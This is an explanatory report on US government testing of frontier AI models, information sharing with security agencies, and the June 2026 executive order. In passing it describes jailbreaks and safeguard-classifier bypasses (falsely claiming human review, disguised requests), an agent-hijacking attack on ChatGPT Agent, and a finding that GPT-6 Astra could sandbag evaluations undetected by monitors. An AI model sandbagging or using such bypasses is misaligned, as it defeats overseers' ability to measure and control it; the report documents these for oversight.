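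CAISI supplies model access and the computing setup, while other agencies contribute threat experts. According to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026), NIST provides the infrastructure that the NSA, Homeland Security and the Energy Department use to probe models for specific vulnerabilities. In the o1 evaluation, cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology testing.

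This saves effort, since a company can deal with one office instead of six, but more of the government also learns about the company's model. One of the taskforce's stated goals is to distribute findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space". A model that is good at finding software flaws could help the NSA spy on foreign networks and protect American ones. NIST has not said whether the agreements limit what agencies may do with the findings.

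### Two published tests from 2024

The Sonnet and o1 evaluations are out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by the company's own assessment it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The models of 2024 could not do anything close to that. Their evaluations still show what a government test measures and how precisely.

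The institutes published their findings on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 only after the companies had released the models. Anthropic released Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the results followed on November 19. The institutes had tested its abilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, as well as its resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the results followed on December 18, with no section on jailbreaks.

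The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models the testers used for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
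| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The American hacking test used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In the o1 evaluation, each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 of the 40, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. It solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

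Small differences in the table mean little. Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%) and the rival solved 14 (35%). With only 40 challenges, the standard error on each score is about 7 percentage points.

One British score for o1 is also uncertain, because two different figures were published. NIST's summary page lists o1 at 36% on the apprentice-level tasks, behind the best comparison model, but the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists it at 46%, level with that model. The summary page could contain an error, since 36% was also Sonnet's score a month earlier.

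Scores also changed between the two exercises. In November, the best score on the apprentice-level tasks was 36%. In December, the best of the comparison models scored 46%, although all of them had also been tested in November. The testers may have changed the agent software or the number of attempts. A ten-point gap between two models tested at different times may therefore come from the test rather than the models.

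For biology, the American testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading data tables. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Similar software also improved o1's results. The British institute tested biology too but did not publish its findings for either model.

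The jailbreak results were the most worrying. Publicly available jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, got past them routinely. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. The institutes noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses and that a company may have further protections against misuse. Since neither institute found that Sonnet was far more capable than models already on sale, Anthropic could reasonably argue that its weak safeguards added little danger. The same results would be a much stronger reason to delay the release of a model like GPT-6 Astra.

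### Flaws that companies fixed in 2025

The clearest evidence that government testing improves products comes from 2025, and some of it concerns products already on the market.

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates software for its user. CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked, and it later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it found two new vulnerabilities that in some circumstances could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

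The team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI and the British institute tested several versions of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, before and after deployment, for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that falsely claiming human review could get a harmful request past an early version. They also disguised requests in ways the classifiers did not recognize. Anthropic patched the first kind of flaw. In response to one of the disguises, it restructured the safeguard system instead of just blocking that attack.

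NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. Those posts also serve the companies' interests, since a flaw found and quickly fixed is good publicity. They don't cover any flaw that a company declined to fix. Anthropic also does not separate the American findings from the British ones. The division was clearer at OpenAI, where CAISI worked on the security of the agent, while the British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen reports.

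Even so, these cases are better evidence than the 2024 scores because each involves a specific flaw and a specific fix, and OpenAI's also includes a date and a response time. They also suggest that long-term access is more useful than a short test before launch. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases, and credits the sustained work with uncovering more complex flaws.

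### What companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own risk framework, so the launch was an obvious occasion to discuss government testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but does not name a government tester. It also does not say whether CAISI examined the model, for how long, or what it found.

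According to the overview, when OpenAI pushed Astra to do badly on purpose in evaluations, a behavior called sandbagging, the model could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke the behavior, so they are not evidence that Astra does it unprompted. The finding still matters for outside testers because a low score, always weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, becomes weaker if the model can hide the ability on request. CAISI has experts read transcripts, but this would help only if the deception showed there, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning.

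Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows why it matters which version a tester receives. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Testing Fable 5 alone would show how well the safeguards hold, but it could badly understate what Mythos 5 can do.

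A company can also refuse access entirely. Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier models, and only a year earlier the company had publicly encouraged other developers to work with both governments. The American and British testers have continued to work together on other models. In 2026, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found trailed the leading American models.

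### More than 40 evaluations

NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024. Some of them covered unreleased models, so the figure is good evidence that testing had become routine and that companies handed over models before release.

NIST's count of more than 40 "such evaluations" refers back to a sentence that covers evaluations of unreleased models, assessments after deployment and "other research", although the figure is often taken to mean 40 tests before release. The work on ChatGPT Agent, for example, took place largely after release. NIST did not break the total down.

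It's also unclear what counts as one evaluation. The Sonnet exercise covered four domains and could count as one evaluation or four. Anthropic submitted several versions of its classifiers, and each round of testing might count separately. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models, and NIST's list of its work includes an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test that model because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Taken literally, the total covers only work under the agreements and so excludes such evaluations, but NIST did not say this explicitly.

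The count does not measure how thorough the tests were. An afternoon of automated questions and two months of attacks by a team of experts would each add one to the total. NIST also did not name the models or the companies, or say which version CAISI received in each case. Companies may have a legitimate reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but that reason no longer applies once the model is on sale.

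Most importantly, NIST did not identify in its May announcement any release that a company had delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a CAISI result. The models that "remain unreleased" are not evidence of this, because a company may not have finished them. The 2025 fixes show that some tests changed products, but not how often. A low number of changed releases would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that companies ignored bad results, that most models posed no serious new danger, or that companies fixed the problems in time.

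NIST could answer many of these questions by listing the released models it has tested, the dates of access, the domains covered and whether the company made changes. The list would not need to describe any method of attack. The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 gave the model names, the domains and far more technical detail than such a list would need, but they left out the length of access and what the companies did with the findings.

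## What do companies and security agencies tell each other in confidence?

CAISI's tests are the best-documented channel between AI companies and the government, but they also exchange information through other offices. Nuclear weapons officials have taught Anthropic to recognize dangerous questions. Companies report software flaws to a federal clearinghouse and warn one another about attacks on their models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, but neither has published the details.

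| Channel | Who sends what to whom | What protects it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Anthropic gives nuclear officials access to Claude; they return a list of warning signs | Secrecy laws on weapons information | That the work exists, and test figures for one filter |
| CISA's 2025 playbook | Companies report attacks on AI systems to CISA, which warns others | Limits on who may see a report; a 2015 law, while in force | Some advisories, usually without the victim's name |
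| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies warn one another | A private agreement | The kinds of information covered |
| Gold Eagle | Finders report software flaws; CISA passes them to the software's maker | Secrecy until a fix is ready; the 2015 law, while in force | The flaw, normally after the fix |
| Cryptography findings | OpenAI and Anthropic report weaknesses to the US government | Consultation on what to disclose and when | That the weaknesses exist |

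### The division of labor since 2024

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, an instruction to the agencies that deal with defense and intelligence. It divided the testing of AI models among agencies by subject and by whether the tests were classified. CAISI became the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risks and had 120 days to develop tests that could draw on classified weapons data. The NSA also had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

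The division was not strict, because Biden told CAISI, the Energy Department and Homeland Security to plan classified chemical and biological tests together. If an agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, CAISI would normally tell the developer and recommend fixes. A company might therefore get a warning without the classified evidence behind it.

In January 2025 Trump ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda. Whatever this one's formal status, the basic division of work is the same as under Biden, with CAISI leading the unclassified evaluations and the NSA handling classified cyber testing. But the NSA has gained influence. Its director decides which models count as covered under the June order, while NIST is only consulted on the process, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

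The NSA had set up an office for this work before the memorandum. The AI security center, announced in September 2023, is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies to protect the defense industry from foreign hackers, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). By August 2026 the NSA was in extensive talks with leading developers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to "all the models", without naming the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

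### Why a company cannot grade its own nuclear answers

Graders need secret data to check a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, because the public literature has gaps and mistakes. A company can't solve this problem by hiring physicists without clearances, who may be able to tell that an answer is plausible but not whether it is right. Officials with clearances may know, but the government can't send the company a list of which answers were correct, because confirming a number would reveal a secret.

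Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration started working on this in April 2024. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a top-secret cloud system, where the agency's experts could question it, and they later tested newer versions. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is moving toward weapons. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told Wired in 2025 that the list was controlled but not classified. This made it useful because engineers without clearances could work with it.

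Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. This is difficult because the same subjects come up in both. A student writing about reactor fuel and someone who wants a bomb might both ask about uranium enrichment. Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, so it did not have to give the government its users' conversations.

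According to results Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missing about one in twenty, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 96%. These are good results, but the true false-alarm rate may not be zero. If the test had 100 harmless prompts, for example, a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with finding no false alarms. On a service with millions of users, a rate that high could mean wrongly flagging many students.

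Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on real conversations, some prompted by news from the Middle East. It dealt with these by having a model review flagged conversations in groups. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing it was on.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a more basic objection in the Wired article. If Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear information, the officials' failure to extract any would not prove that their questions were thorough. Outsiders can't settle this because neither the questions nor the agency's assessment of the answers is public. The classifier's test figures don't settle it either, because they measure whether a program recognizes a dangerous question, not whether Claude could answer it.

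### Warnings about attacks

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. CISA wrote it with companies and foreign partners after two exercises in 2024, in which they practiced responding to an AI security incident.

The playbook consists largely of checklists, which are voluntary to follow. A company that notices an attack tells CISA what happened, which systems the attacker reached and what it has done in response. CISA checks the report, adds what it knows from other sources and warns organizations that may be at risk. The company can mark the report with a color that limits who may see it. Red, for example, restricts it to the people who received it. CISA may also publish an advisory that describes the attack without naming the victim.

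AI companies also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as a new ability that could help someone make a weapon

The agreement covers only risks to public safety and national security. The government is not a party to it, and the companies have not published the text.

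Companies have a good reason to share jailbreaks, since the same trick often works on several companies' models. They have less reason to warn each other about dangerous new capabilities, because doing so reveals how far their research has got. I expect the forum to see many more warnings about jailbreaks than about capabilities, but I can't check this from the announcement.

Agencies sometimes base public advisories on what companies notice. The NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by Chinese AI companies against American ones. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and the company whose model gave the answers can look for signs of it in its own logs. The NSA's announcement does not name the companies that provided evidence, if any did.

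### Gold Eagle and the secrecy of unpatched flaws

The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form its clearinghouse. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop different teams from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to fix first. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14, 2026, under the name Gold Eagle, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

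SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Anthropic, which had promised federal officials early access to its threat intelligence, was likely to take part.

CISA has since explained how a report moves through the system. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how Gold Eagle's software checks each report and looks for duplicates, which are a problem when many people use similar models to search the same program for flaws. A report that qualifies opens a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for handling flaws privately with the software's maker. The maker then writes a fix, and the details normally become public afterward.

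Gold Eagle can't force anyone to fix vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

People keep an unpatched flaw secret because attackers can use it as soon as they learn of it, while users often can't protect themselves until the maker releases a fix. In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin. Its developers confirmed the bug and released patches before disclosing it, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. The secrecy usually has a deadline, so that makers don't put off fixing the flaw. Google's security researchers generally allow 90 days.

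AI makes it harder to choose the deadline. If one company's model can find a flaw, someone else's may find it soon, so the maker of the flawed product should fix it quickly. But a maker that receives hundreds of valid reports at once needs more time.

Companies may also worry about what the government does with an unpatched flaw. The NSA, which advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse, also spies on foreign networks. Agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. The June order contains no rule on whether agencies may exploit flaws that companies submit to the clearinghouse.

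### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that reports an attack or a flaw may worry that customers will sue it, or that regulators will use the report against it. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If a company follows the act's rules, it can't be sued for sharing information about cyber threats. The act also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and lets competitors, such as the Frontier Model Forum's members, exchange warnings without violating antitrust law.

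These protections have become unreliable. Congress let the act lapse on October 1, 2025, revived it that November and then extended it again. In July 2026 the National Law Review warned that the core protections ran only through September 30, 2026. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but unless Congress extends the act again, companies that share information after that date will have to rely on contracts and the general exemption for confidential business information. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a guide for companies considering Gold Eagle, lists liability and confidentiality among the issues to examine before joining.

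Even when it is in force, the act covers only cybersecurity, so it does not protect a company that tells the government its model could help someone make a pathogen.

### The cryptography findings Anthropic published

Encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used system, is secure only if it is hard to work out which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. A powerful enough quantum computer could work them out, so NIST published its first standards for "post-quantum" cryptography in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

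Anthropic had already publicly reported in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find a better attack on HAWK, an experimental post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Publishing was fairly safe because the finding did not require changes to any system in use.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum attack that is faster than earlier methods on very large versions of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but much slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer, said that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would not be nearly enough for the attack, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The other three papers increased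 Anthropic's confidence in lattice systems that lack the extra structure of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose such findings, also had advance notice. The group published its assessment the same day and recommended that organizations continue moving to post-quantum systems.

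The advance notice led to public alarm. On November 29 an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's website before the group had explained why it existed. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and people began to speculate that Anthropic had broken something important. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, said publicly that he didn't think the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A short statement that the finding posed no practical threat would have avoided much of the alarm without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

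### The findings that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

A second, more serious set of findings emerged two days later, on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said this was a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, but declined to name the companies.

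OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves on December 5. In a joint statement, they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

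Without the dates, outsiders can't check how prompt the companies were. Some delay would be reasonable, because a claimed attack may be wrong. In Anthropic's July work, Claude developed an attack on a weakened version of AES, another encryption system, in about a week, but the company's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

Like the government, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare heard before the public did. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Gongora's *Digital security* recounts that when someone asked him what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." These are the two main systems that the post-quantum standards are meant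 to replace. Prince's answer is sensible advice for planning, but it does not confirm that either system is broken.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions about this, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies confine the work to small, defined teams coordinating closely with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not mention a request but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

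### What officials told the public

The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the three agencies said in their joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two descriptions are compatible, but the second is easy to misread as saying there is no threat. A threat could be immediate for a few systems, or affect many systems in a few years, without being "immediate and widespread". Officials and the companies that signed the Accord repeated the phrase after their meeting on December 3, according to Reuters.

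Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed with the American assessment. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, "valid" and related to algorithms in use, but gave no specifics. He added that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection (Smout, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*).

NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards on December 3, after reviewing Anthropic's published research. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reported that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older systems but gave no new dates.

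The existing timetables give mixed evidence of how seriously informed people take the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic are bringing their own migration forward by years, to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse considered Britain's 2031 target for the most important systems sufficient. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange on their most important systems and until the end of 2031 for signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The companies can upgrade faster than a government can, so their earlier date doesn't prove that they see a greater danger.

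The usual argument for keeping a flaw secret is weaker here because no single company can issue a patch. Thousands of organizations have to replace the affected cryptography, which will take years, and the secret may not last that long. New encryption also can't protect messages a foreign intelligence service has already recorded and plans to decrypt later. But publishing a working method now would help attackers against everyone who has not yet upgraded. Withholding the method while telling people to upgrade is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves organizations to decide which systems to replace first without knowing which are weakest.

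Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had proposed a more open approach on November 20, in which AI companies would give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. A list of systems that a model had tried and failed to break would help organizations choose what to rely on, and would help attackers much less than a working method would.

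On November 30, hours before Anthropic published its lattice papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee with Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and intelligence officials, MeriTalk reported. They wanted to know whether advanced models could break encryption and what agencies would need to protect their networks.

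## What does the June 2026 executive order set up, and what is known of its framework?

Cyber findings had already alarmed officials earlier in 2026, before the encryption weaknesses late that year. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Less than two months later, Trump signed an order inviting companies to show such models to the government first.

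### How Mythos changed the administration's policy

Mythos exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Criminals could use the model to look for holes in a bank's software, but a bank that gets access first has a head start on finding and patching them. Anthropic released Mythos on the principle that defenders should get access first, and the June order uses the same principle.

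Newsday (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. The model that alarmed officials came from Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract. By June 2, Anthropic had given another 150 organizations access to it.

At the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials were then considering a stricter plan that would require the Pentagon to safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use. The June order does not contain that requirement.

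### The signing that Trump canceled

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order in the Oval Office the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He is said to have passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice, slow American companies down and help China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he disliked some aspects of the order and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

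Trump's own side was divided over the order. Bessent was reportedly in a faction that wanted it signed. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had urged Trump to make testing mandatory, which went much further than the draft.

The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks but accepted that a participating company would release its model later than one that stayed out. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies recently released six models within three months, and at that rate reviewers with 90 days for each model could have had six to review at once. But Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an order, officials would still get access to models, only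 through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

Trump signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes from the draft. The 90 days became 30, although some in the industry had pushed for 14, and NIST would be consulted through the commerce secretary instead of directly. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

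The order's structure barely changed, as Cooksey says, but the window is one-third as long, which is a real concession to companies that release a new model every few months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the signed order an important step.

### The classified benchmark and the NSA director

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

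A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a way of scoring them. For example, testers might give every model the same simulated company network and record how far each one gets. The agencies also have to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and only "advanced cyber capabilities" count toward it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, so testing for biological and chemical risks still depends on CAISI's agreements.

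The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. NIST is not on that list and has input only on the design of the process.

It is slightly unclear whether the director determines only the threshold or also which models are above it, because the sentence comes directly after the words about setting the threshold. The difference may not matter much, since the official who sets the threshold and controls the scores can in effect decide both.

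Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The public also can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", which seems to mean that companies could run the tests themselves. If so, they would need employees with security clearances, and the LessWrong forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* pointed out that most people at AI labs don't have them.

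The agencies must "maintain" the process as well as develop it, so they can presumably move the threshold. They will probably have to, because a level that only the best models reached in August 2026 could be ordinary a year later, and a fixed threshold would then cover dozens of models. The White House said on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models, but outsiders will have trouble checking that claim if they don't know the threshold.

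Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about the NSA director's discretion. He told the Associated Press that it set a "dangerous precedent" because officials could use it against a company in conflict with them, such as Anthropic. The order does not require the director to publish reasons, which would make such misuse hard to detect.

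### What the 30 days lead up to

Under section 3 of the order, companies can give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before the first outside partner gets the model, and public release may come much later. News reports often describe the period instead as a review before public release. Newsday's story, for example, describes the government vetting models "for up to a month before their public release".

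The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as a trusted partner too, and the first in line. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reads the order this way. Public release typically comes after the partner phase, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

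The order sets no limit on the partner phase. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, about two months later, on June 9. If a full government window came first, the total delay before general release would be roughly six weeks with a partner phase as long as OpenAI's, or three months with one as long as Anthropic's.

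The limit also applies only to covered frontier models. The NSA presumably needs some access to a model to find out whether it is covered, and the order sets no time limit for that stage.

It is also unclear whether the 30 days limit how long officials have the model or how early they get it. The order has no rule on whether officials' access ends when the partners' access begins. Since the process is voluntary, a company could agree to more time in any case.

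### Protections, partners and the clause on licensing

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. "Use" presumably means what officials may do with the model besides testing it.

That last item could be the most important, because a covered model would also be useful for the NSA's spying on foreign networks. The order neither permits nor prohibits the agency's use of a submitted model for its own operations. Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinize the detailed terms before opting in. Because nobody can sue to enforce the order, a company that wants firm protection needs it in a separate contract.

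The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might benefit, since Section 2 directs CISA to help them get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order includes no criteria for choosing partners, no procedure for resolving disagreements and no requirement to publish the partners' names.

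Early access is valuable even to an organization with no interest in security. Ropes & Gray expected that the arrangement might create tiers of companies, with some getting the most capable models before their competitors. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes an extreme hypothetical in which the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes its Democratic counterpart. That would be hard to reconcile with the order's stated purpose, but if the list of partners were secret, the Democrats might not find out in time to object.

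Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft had the same clause. The clause prevents agencies from citing section 3 as authority for a license, but it does not remove their powers under other laws, which section 5 preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's models. The requirements in section 3 are therefore not enough to determine whether companies can really refuse to take part.

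### An imaginary model goes through the process

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Larch, which is excellent at hacking. The company keeps the weights private and wants to sell access in spring 2027. The dates below are invented. "Unknown" means unknown to the public; companies that officials have briefed may know more.

| Step | Public | Classified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
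| February 1: the company asks whether Larch is covered | A company may ask while it is still developing a model | Nothing, as far as the order shows | Which office handles the request and what the company must submit |
| February: the NSA assesses Larch | The assessment concerns cyber capabilities | The benchmarking process and the threshold | Where Larch runs, and whether testers get a version without safeguards |
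| March 15: the NSA director decides that Larch is covered | Who decides, and whom the director consults | How Larch compares with the threshold | Whether the company gets reasons or can challenge the decision |
| March 15 to April 14: officials have access | The 30-day limit and the subjects of the protections | Probably some of the findings | The exact terms, and what happens if officials find a problem |
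| By April 14: the company and officials choose partners | They choose together | Nothing, as far as the order shows | The criteria, the names and who prevails in a dispute |
| April 14: partners get Larch | The purpose of early access | Possibly some advice from officials | How long this phase lasts |
| May 12: the company releases Larch | Section 3 does not authorize a mandatory license | Nothing, as far as the order shows | What officials do if they still object |

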